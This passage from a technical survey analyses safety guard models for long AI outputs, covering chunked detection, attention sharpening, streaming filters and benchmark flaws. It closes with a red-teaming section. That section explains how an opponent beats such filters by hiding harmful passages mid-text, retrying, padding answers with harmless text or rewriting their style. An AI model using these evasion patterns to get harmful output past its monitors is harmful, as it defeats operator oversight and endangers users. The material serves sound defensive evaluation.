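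In the SafetyNIAH results, false alarms grew more slowly than the formula predicts. With 512-word chunks, the six guards' average false-positive rate was 14.22% for texts of one chunk and 16.61% for texts of two. If each further chunk had independently added false alarms at that pace, the rate would have reached about 86% at 64 chunks, but it reached 34.93%. Differences between the guards probably explain part of this, because a guard that readily flags filler soon flags almost everything and then can't raise the average much further.

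The formula is therefore useful as a warning, but an operator shouldn't use it to set a threshold. It is safer to run the chunked filter on real harmless outputs of the relevant length, record the highest chunk score in each, and choose a threshold that few of those scores exceed. This method accounts for any correlation.

Requiring two flagged chunks would also reduce false alarms. In the example with independent verdicts, the rate would drop from 47% to about 13%. But the filter would then miss a harmful passage that fits inside one chunk. Lenin and colleagues similarly object that token-level rules requiring a long run of high scores can't detect a short harmful answer.

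### Attention-head sharpening

The second method leaves the text whole. In the attention heads that are most selective for harmful text, it divides every score by a temperature τ below 1 before applying the softmax function:

weight of token i = exp(eᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ / τ)

The earlier worked example had 100 needle tokens, an advantage of 3 points and 30,000 filler tokens, which gave the needle about 6% of the attention. Halving the temperature from its normal value of 1 doubles the advantage to 6 points and raises the needle's share to about 57%.

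Unlike the direct boost that Chen and colleagues tested, sharpening doesn't require knowing where the harmful passage is, because the selected heads already score harmful text higher than filler and sharpening widens that gap.

Sharpening also widens gaps that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose one filler token scores 5 points above the rest. It gets 0.5% of the attention at the normal temperature, 24% at 0.5, and 89% at 0.3, which leaves 11% for the needle. This may be why moderate sharpening worked best. The team tried 12 settings, combining the top 1%, 5% or 10% of heads with temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At 32,768 words, the best F1 was 56.22, using 10% of heads at a temperature of 0.5. With the same heads at 0.1, F1 was 48.60.

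Sharpening recovers much less performance than chunking on the longest texts, but it slightly improves F1 on the shortest, from 82.71 to 84.32 at its best setting. Sharpening changes calculations inside the model, so an operator can use it only on a guard with open weights, while chunking works with any guard that returns a verdict.

### Routing by length and side

The best setting depends on the text, so the team added a lookup table to choose one. The table has 16 cells, one for each of eight prompt lengths and eight response lengths. For every guard, they filled each cell with the setting that had the highest F1 on 70% of the SafetyNIAH needles, and kept the other 30% for testing. The options include doing nothing. Chunking and sharpening have separate tables.

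In use, the guard first checks the whole text. If it classifies the text as unsafe, that verdict stands. Otherwise, the system looks up the cell for the text's length and side and applies its setting in a second pass, which can still flag the text.

The two test sets most relevant to output filters are Qwen3G-long and RShield-long, which use longer responses as needles. Their texts run from 1,000 to 16,000 words, and the team did not use them to fit any of the tables. The figures are F1 scores.

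| Guard | Qwen3G-long, whole text | Qwen3G-long, routed chunking | RShield-long, whole text | RShield-long, routed chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 13.93 | 84.43 | 11.60 | 76.42 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 16.47 | 78.37 | 19.60 | 69.52 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.34 | 67.54 | 44.93 | 67.16 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 73.99 | 83.84 | 83.68 | 83.59 |
| PolyGuard | 77.46 | 76.92 | 78.07 | 75.85 |
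| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 79.71 | 79.71 | 83.62 | 83.62 |
| Average | 51.82 | 78.47 | 53.58 | 76.03 |

The two NemotronGuards, which were nearly useless on these texts, account for more than 80% of the average gain on both sets. Without them, the average gain would be about 7 points on Qwen3G-long and 5 on RShield-long. PolyGuard got slightly worse on both. Qwen3Guard's scores didn't change, which suggests that its table specifies no chunking for responses of these lengths. Chunking helps weak guards, so an operator whose guard already handles long responses well should expect little from it.

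Sharpening raised the averages less, to 71.41 and 68.81. A filter that flagged every text would score about 70 on Qwen3G-long and 50 on RShield-long, where only a third of the texts are harmful. The RShield-long result is therefore better evidence that chunking separates harmful responses from harmless ones.

On the SafetyNIAH test texts, routed chunking raised F1 from 64.86 to 82.03, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 16.92% to 29.40%. With sharpening, the false-positive rate rose to 21.94%. On Qwen3G-long, chunking raised the rate from 26.33% to 31.53%. On RShield-long, the rate fell from 24.85% to 23.73%, even though the system never withdraws a flag. This is probably because the benchmark counts an unreadable reply to a harmless text as a false positive, and the second pass replaces some of those replies with a readable "safe". Some of the NemotronGuards' gain may also come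 from fixing unreadable replies rather than from reducing dilution.

Harm is much rarer in real traffic than in these tests. On the SafetyNIAH test texts, the gain in F1 corresponds to a rise in recall from about 54% to 84%. If an operator checked 10,000 answers and 3.66% were harmful, the share Mishra and colleagues found in their own set, routed chunking would catch about 110 more harmful answers. It would also flag about 1,200 more harmless ones, or about 11 new false alarms for each new detection. The lookup table contributes to these false alarms because the team chose its settings for the highest F1 on a benchmark where most texts are harmful. An operator could refill the table with settings that keep false positives under a chosen limit.

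Using one fixed chunking setting for each guard provides most of the benefit without the table. Averaged over five test sets, the guards scored 61.77 on their own, 82.16 with fixed settings and 83.56 with full routing. These averages mix F1 with recall on two sets of prompts that contain no harmless texts, so false alarms count for less than they should. Fixed settings also avoid the first pass over the whole text.

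Routed chunking processes 1.44 times as many tokens as a single check at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768. The first pass processes as many tokens as a single check. The remainder implies that the second pass reads well over twice as many tokens as the text contains, presumably because every chunk includes its own copy of the guard's instructions. Sharpening processes 1.48 to 1.76 times as many tokens as a single check. The delay may grow less than the token count, because an operator can check chunks in parallel. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026), which describes a filter that splits up prompts, gives a formula by which 16 workers would check 64 chunks in the time of four checks.

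### Filler that guards had already passed

SafetyNIAH's filler probably makes chunking look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues kept only filler pieces of about 340 words that every screening guard had passed, and in chunked detection, guards (perhaps some of the same ones) judge pieces of similar size cut from that same text.

A guard used in the screening would never flag a chunk that exactly matched a screened piece, because the team ran all guards deterministically. In practice, chunk boundaries fall elsewhere and a chunk often combines parts of two pieces, so false positives remain possible, though they should still be rarer than on unscreened text. The screening also helps a guard that checks the whole text, but probably less, since nobody screened the finished long texts. The rise in false positives from 16.92% to 29.40% therefore likely understates how much chunking would increase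 them on unscreened text.

The tests with other fillers partly address this. The description of these fillers mentions no screening, and the gains persisted:

| Filler | F1, whole text | F1, routed chunking | F1, routed sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 47.0 | 71.0 | 59.0 |
| Computer code | 67.9 | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 57.4 | 74.1 | 67.9 |

Half of these texts are harmful, so flagging everything would score about 67. Chunking scores 71.0 on conversations, only four points higher, and conversations are the closest of the three fillers to what a chatbot writes. The score may be low because guards raise more false alarms on conversations or miss more of the harm in them. Some conversations may also contain harmful passages of their own, so a correct flag on a text labeled harmless would count as an error. Measuring false-positive rates for each filler and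 having people check the flagged chunks would distinguish these explanations.

### Passages cut at a boundary

When chunks don't overlap, a boundary can cut a harmful passage in two. If a passage of n words starts at a random point in a long text and is no longer than a chunk of W words, the probability of a cut is (n − 1) / W. For a 100-word passage, that is 19% with 512-word chunks, 39% with 256-word chunks and 77% with 128-word chunks. Chunks of 64 words always split the passage because they are shorter than it.

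In SafetyNIAH, chunk boundaries cut far more needles than this in the middle of the texts and almost none at the ends. The placement formula puts a 100-word needle at 50% in a 4,096-word text at words 1,999 to 2,098. With 256-word chunks, a boundary falls after word 2,048, so half the needle is in one chunk and half in the next. All the text lengths and chunk sizes are powers of two, so if the splitting starts from the first word, a boundary always falls inside a needle at 25%, 50% or 75% in a text at least four chunks long. A needle at the start or end stays whole if it is no longer than a chunk.

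Despite these cuts, guards checking 256-word chunks flagged about 85% of the harmful 32,768-word texts. If they had caught every needle at the edges but flagged the other harmful texts only as often as harmless ones, the figure would have been about 67%, so they must have recognised many needles from a fragment. But the needles are complete harmful prompts and responses, and half of one is often still plainly harmful. In Qwen3G-long, the original responses average 681 words, and a response of that length always contains at least one complete 256-word chunk. Neither test gives much evidence about how well guards detect a passage whose first half is harmless preparation and whose second half makes sense only with the first.

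The usual remedy is to let neighbouring chunks overlap. *DCD* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions from documents, uses an overlap of 5% to 10% of the chunk size to preserve continuity. That is too little for a filter, because a passage is certain to appear whole in some chunk only if the overlap is at most one word shorter than the passage. With 256-word chunks, a 10% overlap of 26 words guarantees that only passages of up to 27 words appear whole. A 100-word passage needs an overlap of 99 words, which raises the number of chunks in a 32,768-word text from 128 to 209. False alarms would rise too, though probably by less than the formula for independent chunks implies, because overlapping chunks share much of their text.

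Another remedy is to place chunk boundaries where the content naturally divides. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) reports the boundary problem in a detector for sentences that lack support in a source text. The detector removes one chunk of the source at a time and measures how much the sentence's score changes. When the supporting evidence is split across two chunks, removing either has little effect, and the detector may wrongly flag the sentence. The paper recommends chunks that follow the units of evidence. In an output filter, the chunks might be paragraphs, sections or complete sets of instructions.

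### Harm spread over several chunks

Overlap doesn't help when the harmful parts of an answer are pages apart. One section of a report might describe a private person's daily routine, another might give an address, and a third might suggest ways to frighten someone. Each could pass on its own, but together they amount to a guide to harassing that person. Chunking can also create false alarms by removing context. If one chunk introduces a list of claims as racist myths and the next chunk contains the list, the guard checks the racist claims without the rebuttal.

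The first pass in the routing system covers the whole text, so in principle it can catch harm that no single chunk contains. But on 32,768-word texts it catches only 29% of harmful needles, and harm that depends on combining distant parts is presumably harder to detect. After judging each chunk, the filter in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* applies fixed rules to the full prompt. These rules can flag a prompt even if every chunk passed, but only for patterns written into them in advance.

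No test in *LongGuard* isolates harm that arises only when separate parts of an output are combined. The closest is a set of 320 long prompts that imitate earlier conversations. Routed chunking caught all of them with every guard, but each prompt contains many separate examples of harm, so a guard needs to detect only one. The set also has no harmless prompts. A suitable test would split a harmful answer into parts that each pass on their own and place those parts at increasing distances. It would also include harmless answers with the same individual parts but no harmful combination.

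In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) try to preserve the connections between the pieces. Their method uses Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes how the parts of a text relate to each other. One segment may elaborate on another, contrast with it or give a reason for it, and these relations join the segments into a tree. A parser first identifies the relations. An existing guard then scores the segments, and a hierarchical probability calculation combines the scores into a verdict on the whole text. Like chunking, the method needs no new training data and does not change the guard's weights.

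In the racist myths example, a parser could link the list of myths to the sentence that rejects it, and the list could then count for less in the combined score. A plain any-chunk rule cannot do this. In the harassment example, linking the address to the advice on frightening someone could raise the combined score above the score of either part.

Zhang and Wan report better detection on long texts and significantly fewer false positives across several benchmarks and a range of widely used guards. This would improve on plain chunking, which increased recall on SafetyNIAH but also produced many more false alarms. The fairest comparison would set both methods to the same false-positive rate at each length, because plain chunking with a higher threshold would also produce fewer false alarms. It should also report results separately for harm contained in one segment and harm that depends on several,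 since a method could get better at detecting one kind without getting better at the other.

Discourse parsers also make errors. *Worth Their Weights?* (2026) compares several parsers and finds that all of them do better when a word such as "but" or "although" signals the relation. Question–answer and problem–solution pairs usually lack such a word, and both are common in chatbot answers. A parser that misreads one could attach a warning to the wrong passage or miss the link between two halves of a set of instructions.

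## Filters that judge an output while it is being written

In chunked detection, a guard can check each chunk as soon as the model has written it, and the operator can stop the answer at the first chunk that fails. A filter that works this way is called a streaming filter. It can limit how much harmful text the user reads, but it has to judge the answer before the answer is complete.

### Releasing text or holding it back

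The model writes some tokens, the filter scores the text so far, and the system continues, withholds the new text or stops the answer. This repeats until the answer ends.

Suppose the pesticide answer is 1,000 tokens long, the dangerous instructions run from token 701 to token 850, and the filter checks the text every 100 tokens. The first seven checks find nothing. The eighth, at token 800, covers the first 100 harmful tokens, and the filter flags the answer. The user has already seen those 100 tokens if the system releases text as the model writes it, but sees none of them if the system holds each block until the filter has passed it. The table shows how this changes with the interval between checks, for a model that writes 80 tokens per second.

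| Tokens between checks | First check that covers any harm | Harmful tokens shown, released at once | Harmful tokens shown, held back | Wait for the first block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | token 710 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 | token 800 | 100 | 0 | 1.3 seconds |
| 500 | token 1,000 | 150 | 0 | 6.3 seconds |

The table assumes that each check is instant and that the filter detects the harm at the first opportunity. At token 710, the filter would have to detect it when only 10 of the 710 tokens are harmful. If it detects the harm only at token 820, a system that holds back 10 tokens at a time will already have released 110 harmful ones. Holding text back therefore protects the user only if each block is long enough for the filter to detect the harm in it.

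A filter can hold text back for checking without making the answer much slower. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a buffer that keeps the latest chunk hidden while the guard checks it and the model writes the next one. The paper estimates the delay for responses averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, only the last check adds delay at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, because the model takes longer to write a chunk than the guard takes to check one. At 320 tokens per second, the total delay is about a tenth of a second.

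Those estimates may not hold for long outputs. If the guard rereads the whole answer at every check, each check takes longer as the answer grows. The buffer also holds only about 10 tokens, so if the guard needs several chunks to recognise a harmful passage, the user will already have seen part of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't take back text it has already released.

### Judging each token

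The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, gives each token a probability of harm as it arrives. To label every token for training, the team first had a language model label each sentence of a response. Within the harmful sentences, they then labelled content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful and function words, such as prepositions, as harmless. This method is crude because it labels even ordinary nouns as harmful if they appear in a harmful sentence.

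During training, a second scorer judges the complete response from its last token, and an extra penalty keeps the two scorers consistent. If r is the response's probability of harm and m is the highest token score, the penalty is:

penalty = −log(1 − r + r × m)

If r is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. This trains the monitor to mark at least one token as harmful in a harmful response. Without the penalty, the recall of the largest version (seven billion parameters) dropped from 97.2% to 92.4%.

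The monitor stops an answer once it has counted k harmful tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. With k set to 4, the largest version caught 97.2% of the harmful responses in the FineHarm test set and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones.

The count of tokens scored as harmful never resets, which could cause serious false-alarm problems in long outputs. Suppose one harmless token in 1,000 independently gets a harmful score. The chance of reaching four such tokens is about 0.03% in a 300-token answer but 99% in a 10,000-token answer. Tests on FineHarm can't reveal this problem because its harmless responses average only 216 words.

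Li and colleagues also show why an operator can't simply run an ordinary guard on unfinished text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, to judge complete responses. It flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when run once on the full text. When run again after every token, it flagged 36.8% of harmless responses and caught 98.4% of harmful ones. A filter that ignored the response and flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would perform nearly the same on FineHarm, catching 98.8% of harmful responses and flagging 37.5% of harmless ones. The model may well have been judging the prompt when it had only the first few words of an answer.

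Qwen3Guard-Stream, a streaming version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, also works token by token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one output layer that judges the prompt and another that labels each token of the answer safe, controversial or unsafe. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the model's training labels mark everything before the first unsafe token as safe and everything from that token on as unsafe or controversial. In FineHarm, by contrast, the labels return to harmless when a harmful sentence ends.

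Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer after two unsafe tokens in a row, so scattered unsafe tokens don't trigger a flag. Judging unfinished text is less accurate than judging complete responses, however. Across six response benchmarks, the eight-billion-parameter streaming version averages an F1 of 80.4 in strict mode, which treats "controversial" as unsafe, compared with 83.6 for the version that reads complete responses.

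### Judging each sentence

Yu and colleagues built SentGuard, a guard that checks an answer only at punctuation marks. They call the pieces sentences, but they also split the text at commas, so a piece averages only 10 tokens. At each check, the guard receives the user's question and the answer so far, and outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". In the main tests, either "uncertain" or "unsafe" stops the answer.

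To train the guard, the team built StreamSafe, a set of about 61,500 complete and partial conversations. For each harmful response, the annotations mark the earliest sentence that gives evidence of harm. Versions of the response that end before this sentence are labeled "safe", and those that end shortly after it are labeled "unsafe". Adding these partial responses to the training data raised the share of harmful WildGuardTest responses caught within two pieces from 61.3% to 88.7%.

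The harmless responses in the training set are less useful for long outputs. Each response contributes its full text and one partial version of at most six pieces, or about 60 tokens, although training examples can be up to 2,048 tokens long. The guard is therefore trained on almost no long, unfinished, harmless responses, apart from harmless openings taken from harmful ones.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful responses within two pieces. It flagged an average of 7.4% of harmless responses at some point, ranging from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on average caught 69.6% of harmful responses within two pieces and flagged 9.3% of harmless ones. Guards made for complete responses again did badly on unfinished ones. On StreamSafe, WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4 when it read whole responses, but flagged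 45.2% of harmless responses when it checked them piece by piece.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A filter can also try to predict harm before it appears. StreamGuard, described by Kavumba and colleagues, estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. To create a training label for a partial answer, the team had four language models each write four possible continuations. An existing guard then scored every completed answer between 0 and 1, and the average became the label:

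label = (score of continuation 1 + … + score of continuation 16) / 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other 4 score 0, the label is 0.75. A partial answer can therefore get a high label before it contains anything harmful. StreamGuard flags an answer after two consecutive scores above 0.5.

Kavumba and colleagues tested how promptly filters flag harm, using 813 harmful responses from QwenGuardTest, a benchmark released with Qwen3Guard. Annotations mark the sentence where the harm begins in each response, and a flag counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The eight-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the responses on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size, flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%.

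When the team labeled each opening with the highest of its 16 scores instead of the average, on-time flags rose to 95.1%, but false positives on XSTest's harmless responses rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. One harmful continuation out of 16 was then enough to give a harmless opening a high label.

Forecasting is less promising when the harm is hard to predict from the start of an answer. In the pesticide answer, perhaps one continuation in 16 would turn into dangerous instructions. The correct label for the opening would then be about 0.06, so the filter should let it through. Once the instructions begin, StreamGuard has to detect them as any other filter would. The labels are also based on continuations from ordinary Llama and Qwen models, so they may be too low for a model that someone has altered to put harm late in its answers.

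*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to reduce false alarms. A token-level filter may stop an answer at the word "overdose" even if the answer explains how to prevent one. When the first filter in FreoStream flags an answer, a model predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about it and gives a second verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28.4% on average, and FreoStream blocked 7.2%. On four sets of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 17.2% to 12.5%, because the team had also retrained the first filter.

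The model keeps writing during the second check, which can itself write up to 1,024 tokens. Suppose the first filter flags the pesticide answer at token 720, and the second check takes as long as the model needs to write 150 tokens. The verdict then arrives at token 870, after the model has finished the harmful passage. The system could hold that text back until the verdict, but the user would notice a pause at every false alarm.

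The next table compares the four filters. Their test sets differ, so only the figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard are directly comparable.

| Filter | Stops an answer after | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor (7B) | 4 harmful tokens in total | 97.2% | 2.3% | 18% of the response read on average |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B, strict) | 2 unsafe tokens in a row | 92.1% | 4.6% | 89.9% flagged by the end of the first harmful sentence |
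| SentGuard (4B) | 1 "uncertain" or "unsafe" verdict | 97.4% within six pieces | 7.4% | 90.5% flagged within two pieces |
| StreamGuard (8B) | 2 scores in a row above 0.5 | 95.1% | 4.5% | 92.6% flagged by the end of the first harmful sentence |

The delay these filters add depends on how they run. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, or 24% to 97% of the time Llama 3 8B takes to write a token, so a filter running alongside the model could just keep up. *AERIC* reports that the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream increased the average response time by 79.4% on 63 prompts, while AERIC's own monitor, a probe, increased it by 2.3%.

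### Where the harm begins in the test responses

Li and colleagues report that their monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of the tokens on average, and more than 80% of them within the first 30%. These figures depend heavily on where the harm begins. Suppose 90 of 100 harmful responses are harmful from the start, and a filter stops each one after 10% of its tokens. In the other ten, the harm begins at 80% and the filter stops them at 90%. The average stopping point is then 18%. If the filter missed all ten late cases, the average for the responses it stopped would improve to 10%.

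The harm in FineHarm probably begins early. Its harmful responses average 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first would begin about 6% of the way through. Harmful sentences tend to cluster, so the first may come later, but Li and colleagues don't report where harm begins or break down their results by its starting point. An average stop at 18% could therefore mean that the monitor reacts slowly to early harm or quickly to somewhat later harm.

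The share of text a guard reads also depends on the length of the response. For each benchmark, Yu and colleagues report the share SentGuard read before stopping and the average number of tokens it saved. These two figures give a rough estimate of the responses' length and the number of tokens the guard read.

| Benchmark | Share read | Tokens saved | Approximate response length | Approximate tokens read |
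|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 87 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 111 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 180 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 273 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 473 | 22 |

The share varies almost sixfold, yet SentGuard stopped after about 20 tokens on every benchmark. Stopping that early is correct only if the responses are already harmful in their first few phrases. Some of the guard's success may come from distinguishing compliance from refusal, since StreamSafe pairs safe and unsafe answers to similar requests. That distinction wouldn't help with the pesticide answer, where the model is right to comply at first.

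Yu and colleagues count pieces from the start of the response rather than from the start of the harm. In the pesticide answer, the harm begins around the 71st piece, so a filter that flagged it there would fail their tests of detection within the first two, four and six pieces. A filter that wrongly flagged the harmless opening would pass. Their average position for the first flag also leaves out responses that the filter never flagged, so a filter can improve its average by missing late harm.

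The timing test that Kavumba and colleagues used marks the sentence where harm begins in each of 813 responses, but in 91% of them it is the first sentence. Only about 73 responses turn harmful later. StreamGuard missed about 40 responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. If all of these misses were among the 73, StreamGuard would have missed 55% of the harm that begins after the first sentence and Qwen3Guard-Stream 88%. The misses could equally all be among the other 740, so the published rates are almost no use for estimating how well either filter detects late harm.

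These timing tests also do not penalize flags that come too early. A filter that flagged every answer at the second token would count as on time in every case, because the timing set contains no harmless responses. The tests on XSTest would expose such a filter, but not one that flags only answers to suspicious prompts. *NExT-Guard* (2026) likewise counts a response as unsafe if a streaming filter triggers at any time. AERIC's monitor triggered within 64 tokens on 46.6% to 73.6% of harmful requests, but these figures include any answers in which the model refused.

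A better measure is the delay, which is the position of the first flag minus the position where the harm begins. In the pesticide answer, the harm begins at token 701, so a flag at token 800 has a delay of 99 tokens. A flag at token 650 has a delay of −51 tokens, and a tester should count it as premature even though the answer later turns harmful. Testers could report recall, delay and premature flags separately for harm that begins in the first tenth of an answer, in the middle and near the end.

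### Anthropic's output classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier streaming filter built at Anthropic. Its output classifier has a value head, a small layer that turns the classifier's internal state at each token into a score. A classifier that wrote its verdict as the next token performed better, but the researchers chose the value head because it suits streaming. It produces a score as the classifier reads each new token, with almost no extra work, whereas a classifier that writes a verdict has to read a closing instruction and produce a word at every check.

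According to Kavumba and colleagues, the classifier learns to predict from a partial answer whether the finished answer will be harmful. Each partial answer gets the finished answer's label, so even the opening word "The" is labeled harmful if the answer later turns harmful. Kavumba and colleagues consider this a flaw and avoid it by using 16 continuations to label each partial answer. The two methods may differ less than they seem to, because if 6% of the training answers that share an opening turn harmful, a classifier trained on the final labels should also learn a score of about 0.06 for that opening. But most long openings appear only once in a training set, and for those, 16 continuations give a much less noisy label than the single finished answer.

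The 2025 output classifier judged the answer in isolation, so it could miss answers that are dangerous only in light of the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It still gives a score during generation, so it can stop an answer before it is finished.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for judging the prompt and response together, though they compare this with judging the prompt alone. Giving a small Qwen3Guard model the finished response as well as the prompt reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 55.7% to 30.3%, and the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked from 26.2% to 17.1%. On one of the four sets of attacks, however, the success rate rose from 68.8% to 73.3%.

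Placement tests are also harder to interpret for an exchange classifier, which receives the prompt and may flag an answer at its first token just because the question looks dangerous. As with HaloGuard 2.0, matched pairs of safe and harmful answers would show whether the classifier's output depends on the response.

### Whether streaming cures dilution

Streaming removes the dilution caused by text after a harmful passage, because the filter judges the passage before that text exists. Once the filter stops the output, no later text can lower the score. Text before the passage still dilutes it. The table shows what share of the text so far a 100-word harmful passage makes up when the model finishes writing it, for a 32,768-word output.

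| Position of the needle | Share of the finished output | Share of the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A guard that rereads the whole answer so far at each check therefore benefits greatly from streaming when the harmful passage is at the start, a little when it is 25% of the way through, and not at all when it is at the end. Chen and colleagues found that guards reading finished responses already did best with harmful passages at the start. Streaming would help a rereading guard most with these early passages, and could widen the gap in detection between early and late harm.

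A filter that scores each token may do better, because it scores the text while the harmful words are still the most recent. In DeepMind's tests on prompts of nearly a million tokens, probes that used the highest token score caught nearly all the harmful requests, including those at the very end. However, the tests used prompts, not outputs. A streaming filter that stops at the first high score uses the same kind of rule, so it has the same problem with false alarms in long texts.

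The token-level and sentence-level filters in this section were trained on relatively short texts. The maximum training length was 2,048 tokens for SentGuard, 4,096 for the Streaming Content Monitor and 8,192 for StreamGuard, while SafetyNIAH's longest texts have about 43,000 tokens. An operator can keep the input short by giving the filter only the question and the most recent 256 words. Like chunked detection, this limits dilution but can miss harm that depends on distant parts of the answer.

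## Red teaming against an opponent who chooses the placement

In most tests so far, testers spread harmful passages across positions and averaged the results. Some users will instead try different placements until they find one that the filter misses. In red teaming, people or programs attack a system as such a user would, so that its operator learns of the weaknesses first.

### The weakest position

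Suppose a tester measures a filter's unsafe recall at five positions:

| Position | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

If harmful passages are equally likely at all five positions, the filter misses 32% of them. An opponent who knows the recall at each position will always choose the middle, where the filter misses 50%. Raising recall at the start from 0.9 to 1.0 would lift mean recall to 0.70, but this opponent would still succeed 50% of the time. Raising recall in the middle from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift the mean by the same amount and cut the opponent's success rate to 40%.

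The lowest of five measured recalls tends to underestimate the filter's true recall at that position. With 70 needles at each position, as in SafetyNIAH, a filter with a true recall of 0.68 everywhere would show a lowest recall of about 0.62 on average, by chance alone. A tester can avoid this bias by using half the needles to find the weakest position and the other half to measure recall there. Testing only a few positions can also overestimate the filter's worst recall, because its weakest point may lie between two of them.

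Worst-case recall is a conservative estimate for an output filter, because the user can't control exactly where the harmful part of an answer appears, whereas a user attacking a prompt filter has full control over placement.

### Repeated tries

If a filter has recall r and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries gets through is:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − r^k

| Tries | Always at the start (0.9) | Random position each time (0.68) | Always in the middle (0.5) |
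|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 41% | 85% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 98% | 99.9% |

An opponent who doesn't know which of the five positions is weakest can try each once. The chance that the filter misses at least one passage is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 87%. Even at a recall of 0.99, the chance of at least one miss reaches 63% after 100 tries.

An opponent's attempts are not fully independent. Many filters always give the same result for the same text. A recall of 0.5 could also mean that the filter always detects half of all harmful passages and never detects the other half. Putting new filler around the same passage would then not help, and the chance of a miss would stay at 50% however many times the opponent tried. A tester can measure this by placing each harmful passage in ten different fillers and counting the passages that the filter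 misses at least once.

The operator has some control over the number of tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) left out commercial models partly because companies often suspended accounts that sent harmful requests. If an operator closes an account at the first flag, the opponent in the example has a 50% chance of success on the first try with each account and has to open a new one after each failure. This policy also closes harmless users' accounts whenever the filter raises a false alarm.

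### Harmless text around a harmful answer

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how much added text can change a verdict in *Know Thy Judge*. They tested four judges, models that researchers use to label outputs when there are too many for people to read. Three were also tested as guards on SafetyNIAH, and the fourth is a classifier made for HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks on language models.

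The team took 100 answers that people had already labelled, 50 harmful and 50 harmless. They added harmless text after each answer, or both before and after it, and left the answer unchanged.

| Judge | False-negative rate, original answers | Text added after | Text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
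| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

WildGuard was the best judge of the original answers, missing one harmful answer out of 50. With text added in either way, it labelled all 100 harmful answers safe. A tester who chose a judge by its score on short, clean answers would therefore have chosen WildGuard.

ShieldGemma's misses fell from 25 to 14 in one variant and rose to 45 in the other. Its average false-negative rate over the two variants is 0.59, close to the original 0.50, so the average obscures most of the effect. An opponent would use the variant that caused 45 misses. The HarmBench classifier's increase from six misses to 12 could be partly chance, but with longer added text, at least 8,000 characters after the answer, its false-negative rate reached 0.94.

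Dilution can't explain all of this, because the content of the added text also pointed towards a safe verdict. With SafetyNIAH's neutral filler, WildGuard caught about three quarters of harmful texts at 1,024 words, but here it caught none after the team added a few hundred words. A control with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the drop in detection comes from length and how much from content.

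An opponent can also vary things other than placement, such as writing style. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers in three other styles. One style raised the HarmBench classifier's false-negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36, although a person who labelled the rewritten answers agreed with at least 99% of the original labels. The lowest recall a tester finds across positions is therefore the worst case only for the wording tested.

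### When the judge shares the filter's weakness

A red-team exercise can produce thousands of outputs, so a judge usually decides which are harmful. If the judge misses the same passages as the filter, the results don't include those failures.

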